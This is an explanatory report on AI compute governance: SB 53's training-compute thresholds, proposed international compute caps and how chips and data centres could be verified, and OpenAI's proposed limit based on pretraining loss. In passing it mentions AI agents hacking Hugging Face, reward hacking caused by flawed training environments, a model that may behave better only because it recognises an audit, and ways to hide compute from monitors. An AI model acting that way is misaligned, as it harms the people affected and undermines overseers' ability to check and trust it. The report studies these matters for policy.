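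In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 did not apply. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Its definition of a critical incident may also have contributed, because most of the categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm.

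Under SB 53, a developer that has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, and a large frontier developer must have a safety framework. Training a new model below that threshold therefore does not necessarily exempt a developer from the law. But many of the law's duties apply to particular frontier models, and a model trained with less compute is not legally a frontier model, even if it is more capable.

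### Compute used after training

Running a trained model also takes compute, known as inference compute. A model can use more of it to reason at greater length, try a task repeatedly or work as an agent for hours. None of the thresholds that Ansari compares in *Beyond Training* includes inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer compensated with more inference compute, but these figures are illustrative, not measured.

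In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from seven models attempting a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement.

Ten times the inference compute improved results much less than 18 months of progress in the models did. With 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. At least on this task, more inference compute helped a good model do more but did not let a weak one catch up.

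The extra inference was also tiny beside the cost of training. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model the size of V3 would need roughly

2 × 37 billion × 100 million = 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP

for the larger budget. That is less than a four-hundred-thousandth of V3's training compute. Adding one attack's inference to the training total would make no practical difference to whether the model crossed a threshold.

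Reinforcement learning has changed the relationship between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. SB 53 includes this later training in its compute total. But even an accurate count of operations can be a poor proxy for capability if a unit of compute adds more capability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

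### What a threshold can survive

If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls sixfold each year, a cap meant to keep that capability out of reach would have to be 216 times lower after three years, and would by then restrict a great deal of ordinary work. A threshold can remain useful despite the same progress as long as the most advanced models still exceed it. Regulators would have seen the capability when it first appeared in those models, and could decide then what to do about later models that reach it with less compute.

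The Anthropic disclosure is more damaging to the case for a threshold because the frontier models themselves fell below it. When a threshold is that high, regulators may never see the first example of a new capability, even if every company reports honestly and nobody tries to evade the threshold.

Inference is a larger problem for a cap than for a threshold that triggers legal duties. Once a model exceeds such a threshold, its developer's duties continue however long customers run it, so inference matters mainly when it makes a model below the threshold dangerous. A cap gives every developer a reason to move spending from training to inference, just as Nvidia's engineers improved memory speed when export rules limited processing power. Hooker objects that compute is only loosely linked to risk. That objection is more serious for a cap when the model caught is harmless, but it applies equally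 to both when a dangerous model falls below the limit.

A limit on individual runs would also leave most algorithmic research unrestricted. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing FlashAttention, a widely used method for making language models run faster, took 6.22 × 10^20 FLOP, about 160,000 times less than 10^26. Reporting thresholds are not meant to slow research, so this is not a flaw in them.

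A limit on a country's or company's total compute might slow research more than a threshold on individual training runs. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as depending partly on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also slows the discovery of better methods. But their model assumes that there is no runaway improvement in software alone, so it cannot show that a compute limit would prevent one. That question matters for treaty proposals that use caps.

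### Changing the number

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that laws for large developers set the threshold at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress. If the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic applied to efficiency everywhere, the annual gain would be 36-fold and the cut would offset less than eight months. Lawmakers would need to lower the threshold repeatedly or let a regulator do it.

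A lower threshold covers more models, including more unremarkable ones. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. A well-funded startup could also afford a run that costs about $17 million. California's revenue test would protect such companies from the heaviest duties, so a 10^25 threshold would be less burdensome there than it would be without the test.

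Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Erben and colleagues have proposed raising Europe's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Training runs have grown, so a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. But the higher threshold would exclude most of 2026's Claude models unless the Commission designated them individually. The European threshold should stay where it is, at least until regulators have a better way to identify frontier models.

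A threshold could also move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date would catch 14 to 16 models a year, a steady and manageable number. Such a rule would adjust for growth in compute but not for gains in efficiency. A company that trained a huge, inefficient model would raise the threshold for everyone, and a more capable model trained with less compute could then escape the rule.

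### Counting more, or testing directly

Regulators could add inference to the count, as Transformer suggested in 2024. Inference is harder to count than a single training run because it is spread over millions of requests, many of them private. The company that trained a model may not be the one running it, and nobody can total the use of a model that people have downloaded to their own computers. Ansari found that 15 of 20 proposed tools for governing inference already have a commercial technical basis, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

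Capability tests measure the danger more directly than training compute does. Regulators could require them for any model that matches the performance of those above the threshold, which would close the gap that Anthropic's disclosure exposed. But testing every model would be expensive, and the tests come only after training, when a company may already be using the model internally. Testers need to be independent. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's advisers have suggested that the state assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

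### Regulating companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest AI developers as companies, instead of deciding model by model what to regulate. The rules could apply to companies that spend heavily each year on AI research and development. They would govern a company's security, internal use of AI and research practices, whatever the size of any one training run.

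METR's findings strengthen the case for regulating whole companies rather than individual training runs. Much of the acceleration at Anthropic involved unreleased models and changes in how the company did research, which a regulator could examine more easily at the company level. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the rules by splitting or shrinking a training run. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already go part of the way with their revenue tests, but research spending is the better test because a laboratory with plenty of investment and nothing to sell can escape a revenue test.

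Company-based rules would miss a small developer that built something dangerous cheaply, which becomes easier as algorithms improve. They could also burden a large company whose AI work is harmless. A sensible law could cover big spenders automatically and let regulators add a smaller developer based on tests of its model, though someone would still have to run those tests.

California is considering measures aimed at AI research. On 16 November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published recommendations called "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters reports that they would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The recommendations would also allow limits on the use of AI to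 design AI. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes this as a power to cap the compute that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research.

None of this is law, and legislators do not return until 7 December. The disclosure rule would give regulators some of the information that Tadepalli and METR lacked when they tried to explain Anthropic's acceleration. The cap would be harder to enforce, because human researchers and AI agents run their experiments on the same chips, and officials would have to decide whether each experiment was a human's or an agent's.

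## Proposals for an international cap on AI compute and how it would be verified, 2023–2026

The thresholds in American and European law do not stop anyone from training a larger model, and they do not apply to developers who serve only the Chinese market. Since 2023 several groups have drafted international agreements that would cap AI training, the supply of chips or both, but no government has adopted one.

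### A ban above 10^24 operations

A draft treaty from 2023 would have banned developing any AI system that used more than an agreed amount of compute. States could have revised the limit later, and they would have started talks on an agency to enforce it. Each state would also have reported its "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, but the draft did not define that phrase, so a government could have decided for itself what to report.

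A companion policy paper proposed exempting a multinational research laboratory from the cap. This exemption undercut the case for a cap, because if nobody knows how to control a system trained above the limit, the laboratory doesn't know either.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), proposed specific compute limits in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22 FLOP. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to move into monitored sites. The aim is to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades.

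The proposed cap and monitoring threshold are both low. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times as much compute as the cap would allow, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 20 times the cap. At DeepSeek's price per operation, a run at the cap would cost about $1.7 million and one at the monitoring threshold about $17,000. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 16 chips would take six years to reach the cap but three weeks to reach the monitoring threshold.

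In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI's Peter Barnett explains that the limit applies to training because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. Nobody could prove that a government had deleted every copy of a model. Training is therefore the bottleneck, much as making fissile material is for a bomb. Under the regime he describes, people could keep using existing models, but states would restrict research into better algorithms and into training across many sites.

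### Plan A's ceilings on chips and robots

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the scenario AI 2027, published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan, *AI 2040* (usually called Plan A), is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. The project puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

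The United States and China would move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that both could audit. They would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers would use AI systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Unlike MIRI, the AI Futures Project wants compute to keep growing. Capabilities would rise mainly through more chips, while governments held back new algorithms. The reason, one co-author writes in *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, is that algorithms leak to secret projects, but guards can protect a building full of chips. Plentiful compute would also let developers choose safer, less efficient methods, such as having models reason in readable text.

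Plan A would cap the growth of hardware production, according to terms quoted in a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*. The participating countries would confine AI-run industry to monitored special economic zones and limit growth in the production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year. The American ceiling for 2032 would be 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. Permits would be scarce enough to cost about $200,000 per robot.

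Five billion actual H100s, at 700 watts each, would draw 3.5 terawatts, about seven times the average electricity consumption of the United States. Plan A must therefore assume much more efficient chips, a much larger power supply or both. If the robot ceiling also quadrupled each year, it would pass a billion robots in 2034.

The robot ceiling partly serves the same purpose as the 1946 limits on machine tools. If the deal collapsed, a country with billions of robots could quickly build new chip factories. The reviewer expects this ceiling to be the hardest part to negotiate, because a per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, the United States would reject a limit based on existing numbers, and negotiators would have to define a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two.

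Another response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no real procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap because the two governments would have to agree again every time they raised the ceiling.

### If the deal collapses

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that growing stocks of compute would make a failed deal more dangerous than no deal. It estimates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway process of AI improving AI about five times faster. At that rate, the process would be about 25 times faster after the first hundredfold increase and 625 times faster after the second. A process that would have taken a year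 in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If either side detected a violation, it could destroy the other's chips or shut them down by withholding encrypted messages they needed to keep running. Both would keep a smaller reserve at home.

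Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence gives each side a reason not to strike, whereas under Plan A a government would have to strike knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return, and probably its chip factories and robots. The objection is persuasive. Britain and the United States stopped dismantling German factories once they were paying for the damage, and they had far less at stake than a government that would lose most of its own economy.

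Forethought leans towards capping hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more chips if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to scrap data centres already built. However, better software is easier for a secret project to steal, and Forethought is not sure which course is safer overall.

### Counting the chips

Under any of these agreements, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, owned by companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, and the factories depend on a few suppliers of lithography machines and memory. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a licensed data centre. Barnett expects this to be much easier than tracing chips that companies have already sold.

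The closest thing to a trial of these proposals is the American export-control system, which smugglers have repeatedly evaded. A treaty would give inspectors rights that American officials lack in China, but it would also require an honest account of chips sold years earlier.

Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to Plan A, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan's authors think the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* quotes a separate median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Both figures are forecasts, not measured error rates.

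Even a small share of untraced chips can provide a lot of computing power. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the untraced 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. If a state could use them all together at the speed DeepSeek achieved, they would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and 10^26 in 24 days. Even 0.5% would reach the cap in 17 hours.

MIRI's cap therefore demands much better chip tracking than Plan A does. Plan A can tolerate a small secret project because such a project should fall behind the permitted ones, whose compute keeps growing. Alexander says Plan A calculates that 1.5% of today's compute would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That calculation depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is much harder to forecast than the number of chips.

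### Finding the data centres

Satellites and electricity records should reveal the largest sites. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 150,000 of them in one place would draw about 210 megawatts, enough for a fair-sized town. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

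The research group Epoch AI already tracks some of the biggest data centres using satellite images and building permits, but their owners are not trying to hide them. Its work therefore cannot show how often analysts would miss a disguised site or mistake an ordinary factory for a data centre.

Detection gets harder as the permitted cluster gets smaller. A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws 1.4 megawatts, which is unremarkable for an industrial building. MIRI's limit of 16 chips corresponds to about 22 kilowatts, the output of a public electric car charger. Satellites will not detect a load that small, so verifying a cap that low depends on chip records and on people willing to report violations.

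### Checking what a declared site does

A power meter outside a data centre would be the least intrusive check, since it would reveal nothing about the software. Unfortunately it also reveals little about how much computation took place:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead.

The meter gives only the total. The energy per operation varies with how the chip does the work, and the operator controls that.

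Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much extra work an operator could hide behind the same power reading on Nvidia A100 chips. They assumed that the meter gave true readings and that the operator had done the work it declared. In the worst case, the hidden work came to 116% of the site's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. An adversarial schedule hid at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and every other restriction in the paper applied.

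At a site able to perform 10^26 operations in a month, 5.9% is 5.9 × 10^24 operations, almost six times MIRI's cap. Power readings could support other checks on a site of that size but could not enforce the cap.

MIRI has since designed a more ambitious system. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants to record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI servers, but without showing it to the inspectors. It would work like this:

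1. Devices on the cables compute a hash of the passing data. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that anyone can check against the original but cannot use to reconstruct it. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The owner keeps the data and lists which job each part belongs to.
3. Later, the inspectors pick jobs at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed evaluation room at the site.
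4. Each side's own computers repeat the job and compare the result with the record. If the computers agree, they release a minimal verdict to both governments.

Neither side would have to trust the other's chips. Simple optical parts would split each signal so that both sides could see it, or ensure that it travelled in only one direction. These parts contain no software, and inspectors could take samples away to examine under a microscope.

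Repeating a job exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the answer slightly. Earlier fixes slowed the system by about 20%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. The demonstration used a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than V3, and the software is not yet efficient.

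The cable devices are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) offers a method for building them, but the whole system exists only as a design. *If you can't trust then verify*, an introduction that Cankaya reviewed, reports his warning that many pieces still need extensive work. Alexander expects the technology to take one to two years, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, estimates a few years if governments make a serious effort.

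Cankaya also considers replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. In one published test, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, thousands of times longer than running the model. But 100 such chips could complete 3,000 of these proofs in less than seven hours, so the method might be practical if inspectors checked only a sample.

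### How many checks are enough

The case for sampling rests on a simple formula. If a fraction *p* of an owner's reports is false, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The next table applies it to a site that performs 10^26 operations, assuming that every report covers the same amount of work.

| Checks, all passed | Largest false share, with 95% confidence | Work that could be hidden (FLOP) |
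|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3 × 10^24 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3 × 10^23 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10^23 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 × 10^22 |

About 300 checks would reduce the hidden work to MIRI's cap, and 3,000 would reduce it to a tenth of that cap. The number of checks does not depend on how many reports the site produces, so sampling requires little effort at a large data centre.

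These error rates were calculated, not measured. They assume that every check of a false report exposes it and that the reports cover all the work on the site. A hidden radio link or an unrecorded cable would make the second assumption false. Cankaya therefore adds guards, sensors and electrical filters, but says a practical test of whether a skilled team could get past them still needs to be done.

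Hardware errors could also make honest jobs fail their checks. If this happened to one job in a thousand, 3,000 checks would produce three apparent violations on average. If inspectors ignored these failures, a cheat could blame real violations on hardware errors, but treating each failure as a breach would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to measure the normal fault rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate failures. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with nuclear material unaccounted for, but it has had decades to learn which discrepancies are normal.

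### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Records and instruments cannot rule out an undeclared site. MIRI's proposed agreement adds interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market in chips. Barnett thinks interviews could work because few people can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme. But a researcher could move to a country outside the agreement.

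Nobody can put an error rate on this part of the system. Plan A's co-author roughly estimates a 20% chance that a secret project would still overtake the deal or come close enough to force a response. This is a personal judgement, but it is high enough to show that even the plan's supporters do not consider the other checks sufficient.

### Would monitoring expose secrets?

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also applies to data centres. War on the Rocks points out that one cluster may run both commercial and secret government work, so inspectors looking for banned training could learn about all the work done there.

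Cankaya's design largely addresses this problem for commercial sites, because the owner's data would never leave the building and the inspectors would receive only hashes and a verdict. A dishonest inspector could still leak information by rigging their computer to fail. Each failure would reveal one bit, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

Military data centres are harder to verify because a government may want to hide both their existence and what they do. Barnett sees this secrecy as an obstacle to tracking chips and to proving that a state has no secret research programme. A government could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they had no power, but it would lose the use of them. Exempting military sites would leave the projects that a rival fears most outside the cap.

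An inventory of data centres can also be used as a list of targets, which is the risk Iran fears from inspections. Plan A proposes that both countries deliberately accept that kind of risk by putting their new chips where the other can destroy them. The sealed rooms do not make this easier to accept.

### Would better algorithms make the cap obsolete?

Algorithmic progress would soon wear down MIRI's cap. Most of 2026's Claude models used at most 100 times as much compute as it allows. If the compute needed to match them fell sixfold a year, a developer could do it within the cap after

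ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

At threefold progress it would take just over four years, and at sixtyfold just over 13 months.

Barnett responds that governments could lower the cap. With sixfold progress each year, they would have to cut it from 10^24 to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in three years, which is below MIRI's original threshold for monitoring. Sixteen H100s could perform that much computation in about ten days. Governments would therefore also have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips.

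Training spread over many sites creates the same difficulty sooner, since each site could stay below the limit. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, and using intelligence agencies. He concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection by the internet providers.

A falling compute cap can't keep up with algorithmic progress for long unless governments also limit research. Barnett thinks they would need such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. He classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a published method. But interviewing researchers to check compliance would be much less useful once AI did most of the research, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up research considerably.

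The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their algorithms instead of keeping them secret. A company that had to share every discovery would have less reason to race for the next one, and outsiders could check its work. But secret projects could also read the algorithms. A co-author estimates that they could use 38% of all progress under full publication, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. Both approaches might slow research, but neither would stop it, so a compute cap can be effective for some years but probably not for decades.

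### Would denying chips to a rival work better?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a rival such as China would cheat on any AI treaty, and that Western countries should deny it supplies instead. They are right that nobody should rely on treaty inspections now, because those inspections don't exist yet.

Even imperfect detection can discourage cheating, because a government that secretly broke the agreement would have to escape notice every time. If each hidden job had a 1% chance of being checked, a project that ran 300 of them would be caught 95% of the time. That risk would deter a government that feared the consequences of exposure, as Germany did in 1921 but no longer did in 1935.

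Denial may preserve an American lead, but it places no limit on American companies. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory can reasonably prefer denial to a cap. MIRI, however, expects superintelligence to be dangerous whoever builds it, and denial does not restrict the largest training programmes.

Denying a country chips may make a later cap harder to verify. A cap is easiest to police while a few factories make nearly all the chips. American restrictions have encouraged China to build its own chip industry, so inspectors would increasingly need access to Chinese factories. Governments that expect a cap may also stockpile chips before it starts.

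A deal would also carry risks for the United States. Forethought reports that, under Plan A, the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would also have the published algorithms. Alexander sees this as a reason for China to accept, since China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, but it is an equally good reason for the US Congress to refuse.

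Plan A is more concerned with the deal collapsing than with cheating. One author puts the chance of it breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years at about 50%, or roughly 7% a year. The historical cases support that emphasis, since members openly withdrew from both the naval treaties and the Iran deal.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are discussing AI, but they are far from agreeing to a cap. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that Washington had announced a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. China said in its account that AI should remain under human control.

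US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if written down, it would govern how armies use AI and would not limit chips or training.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project turned to smaller steps, publishing proposals for verified disclosure of how AI companies allocate their compute and for slowing AI progress by changing that allocation. Disclosure would give inspectors a reason to build and test their equipment before a treaty depended on it, though it would not itself limit compute.

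## Limits based on how well a model predicts text, November–December 2026

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges, because uranium enriched to 3.67% has already had almost two-thirds of the enrichment work that a bomb requires. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a similar shift for AI, from measuring a model's inputs to measuring the partly trained model. Developers would agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning turns it into something customers can use.

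### A score for guessing the next token

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score it, developers run it on text it has not seen and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its loss is

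(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77.

A model that assigned 100% probability to every correct token would have a loss of 0. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.15. That is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November. They were measured on a sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. The last column below converts the loss into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

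| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it | Typical probability |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |

The improvement in loss looks small compared with the abilities that came with it, and Pachocki thinks this is why loss is useful. OpenAI has tracked it for years, while the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely stopped being informative by GPT-4. Developers can also measure loss before they know what to test for, and it means the same thing whether people or AI systems designed the model.

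Pachocki worries mainly about AI improving pretraining. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one model suddenly began solving important ones. Pachocki thinks a similarly sudden rush of advances could come in pretraining research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

The proposal is therefore that developers promise not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second AI system checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct. Pachocki did not give a number for the limit, but expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

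OpenAI may be close to that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the newer rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, compared with 17 and 28 months at the older rate.

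The faster rate may not last if it came from a backlog of ideas, which can run out. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Pachocki similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute, and only a small part to automation. But even at the slower rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half, which is not long to invent a new way of monitoring AI.

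### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Companies' model losses are hard to compare because companies test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 300, but one splits the file into 400 tokens and the other into 300. Their average losses per token are 0.75 and 1.00, although both average 0.30 per byte.

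Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819, according to the newsletter thezvi. The two companies divide text in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested that other comparisons might need to measure loss per byte and use new test data.

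A second weakness is that loss does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knew beforehand that mathematical breakthroughs would begin at a loss near 0.76, so nobody can say what a limit of 0.70 would prevent.

No one knows how low loss can go. Some text is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero. If the minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller drops in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence near the minimum, so negotiators could not treat equal drops in loss as equal gains in capability.

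The fourth weakness is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering the loss. Kaplan's reply focused on this problem.

### Stopping the weaker model first

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. They range from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.225 for an unreleased model from November 2026. Anthropic measured them on its own scale, so they cannot be compared with OpenAI's.

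He then compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning helped raise the score by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

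If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, a limit on pretraining still restricts what later training can achieve, but the restriction could be very loose. thezvi points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made with reasoning models in that time.

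The comparison with uranium fails because no formula gives the amount of reinforcement learning needed to take a model from a loss of 0.76 to a dangerous ability, and a better training method can change that amount. By contrast, engineers can calculate the separative work needed to enrich uranium from 3.67% to 90%.

### Making the number worse

Kaplan's second objection applies Goodhart's law. A developer near the limit could make a model predict text slightly worse without lying about the result or making the finished product less capable. According to 机器之心, the developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or leave the test data in a format unfamiliar to the model.

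Making a model's loss look worse would also cost a company almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower its score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or deliberately hide what the product could do. This is a strong argument against using loss as the only limit, but not against publishing loss for information, since a company that faces no limit has little reason to make its model look worse.

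### More reinforcement learning

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to use smaller base models and do more reinforcement learning on them. They might also move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit would not apply.

Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are artificial tasks with automatic rewards. A mistake in one can teach a model to pursue the reward instead of doing what people want. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed environments to some recent incidents.

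As further evidence, Kaplan cited an automated audit of misalignment in which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, with the smallest base model, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, with the strongest base model, scored 2.67. The audit covered only these four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

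OpenAI, however, has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects stronger pretraining to produce better monitors too. It is unclear from the evidence so far which danger is greater. The incentive to shift towards reinforcement learning is easier to predict, since companies have already made large gains that way.

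Researchers could also keep improving their methods during a pause in pretraining, a part of Kaplan's argument that Lorica (2026) highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. When the developers reached their monitoring milestone and lifted the limit, the next model could therefore be much stronger than the last.

### What Kaplan would measure

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* adds that outside auditors would work inside the companies.

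Anthropic already reports that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work since August and taken some part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The gap between the two figures shows how much depends on the definition of "led", so a 30% limit would mean little if each company could decide what counted.

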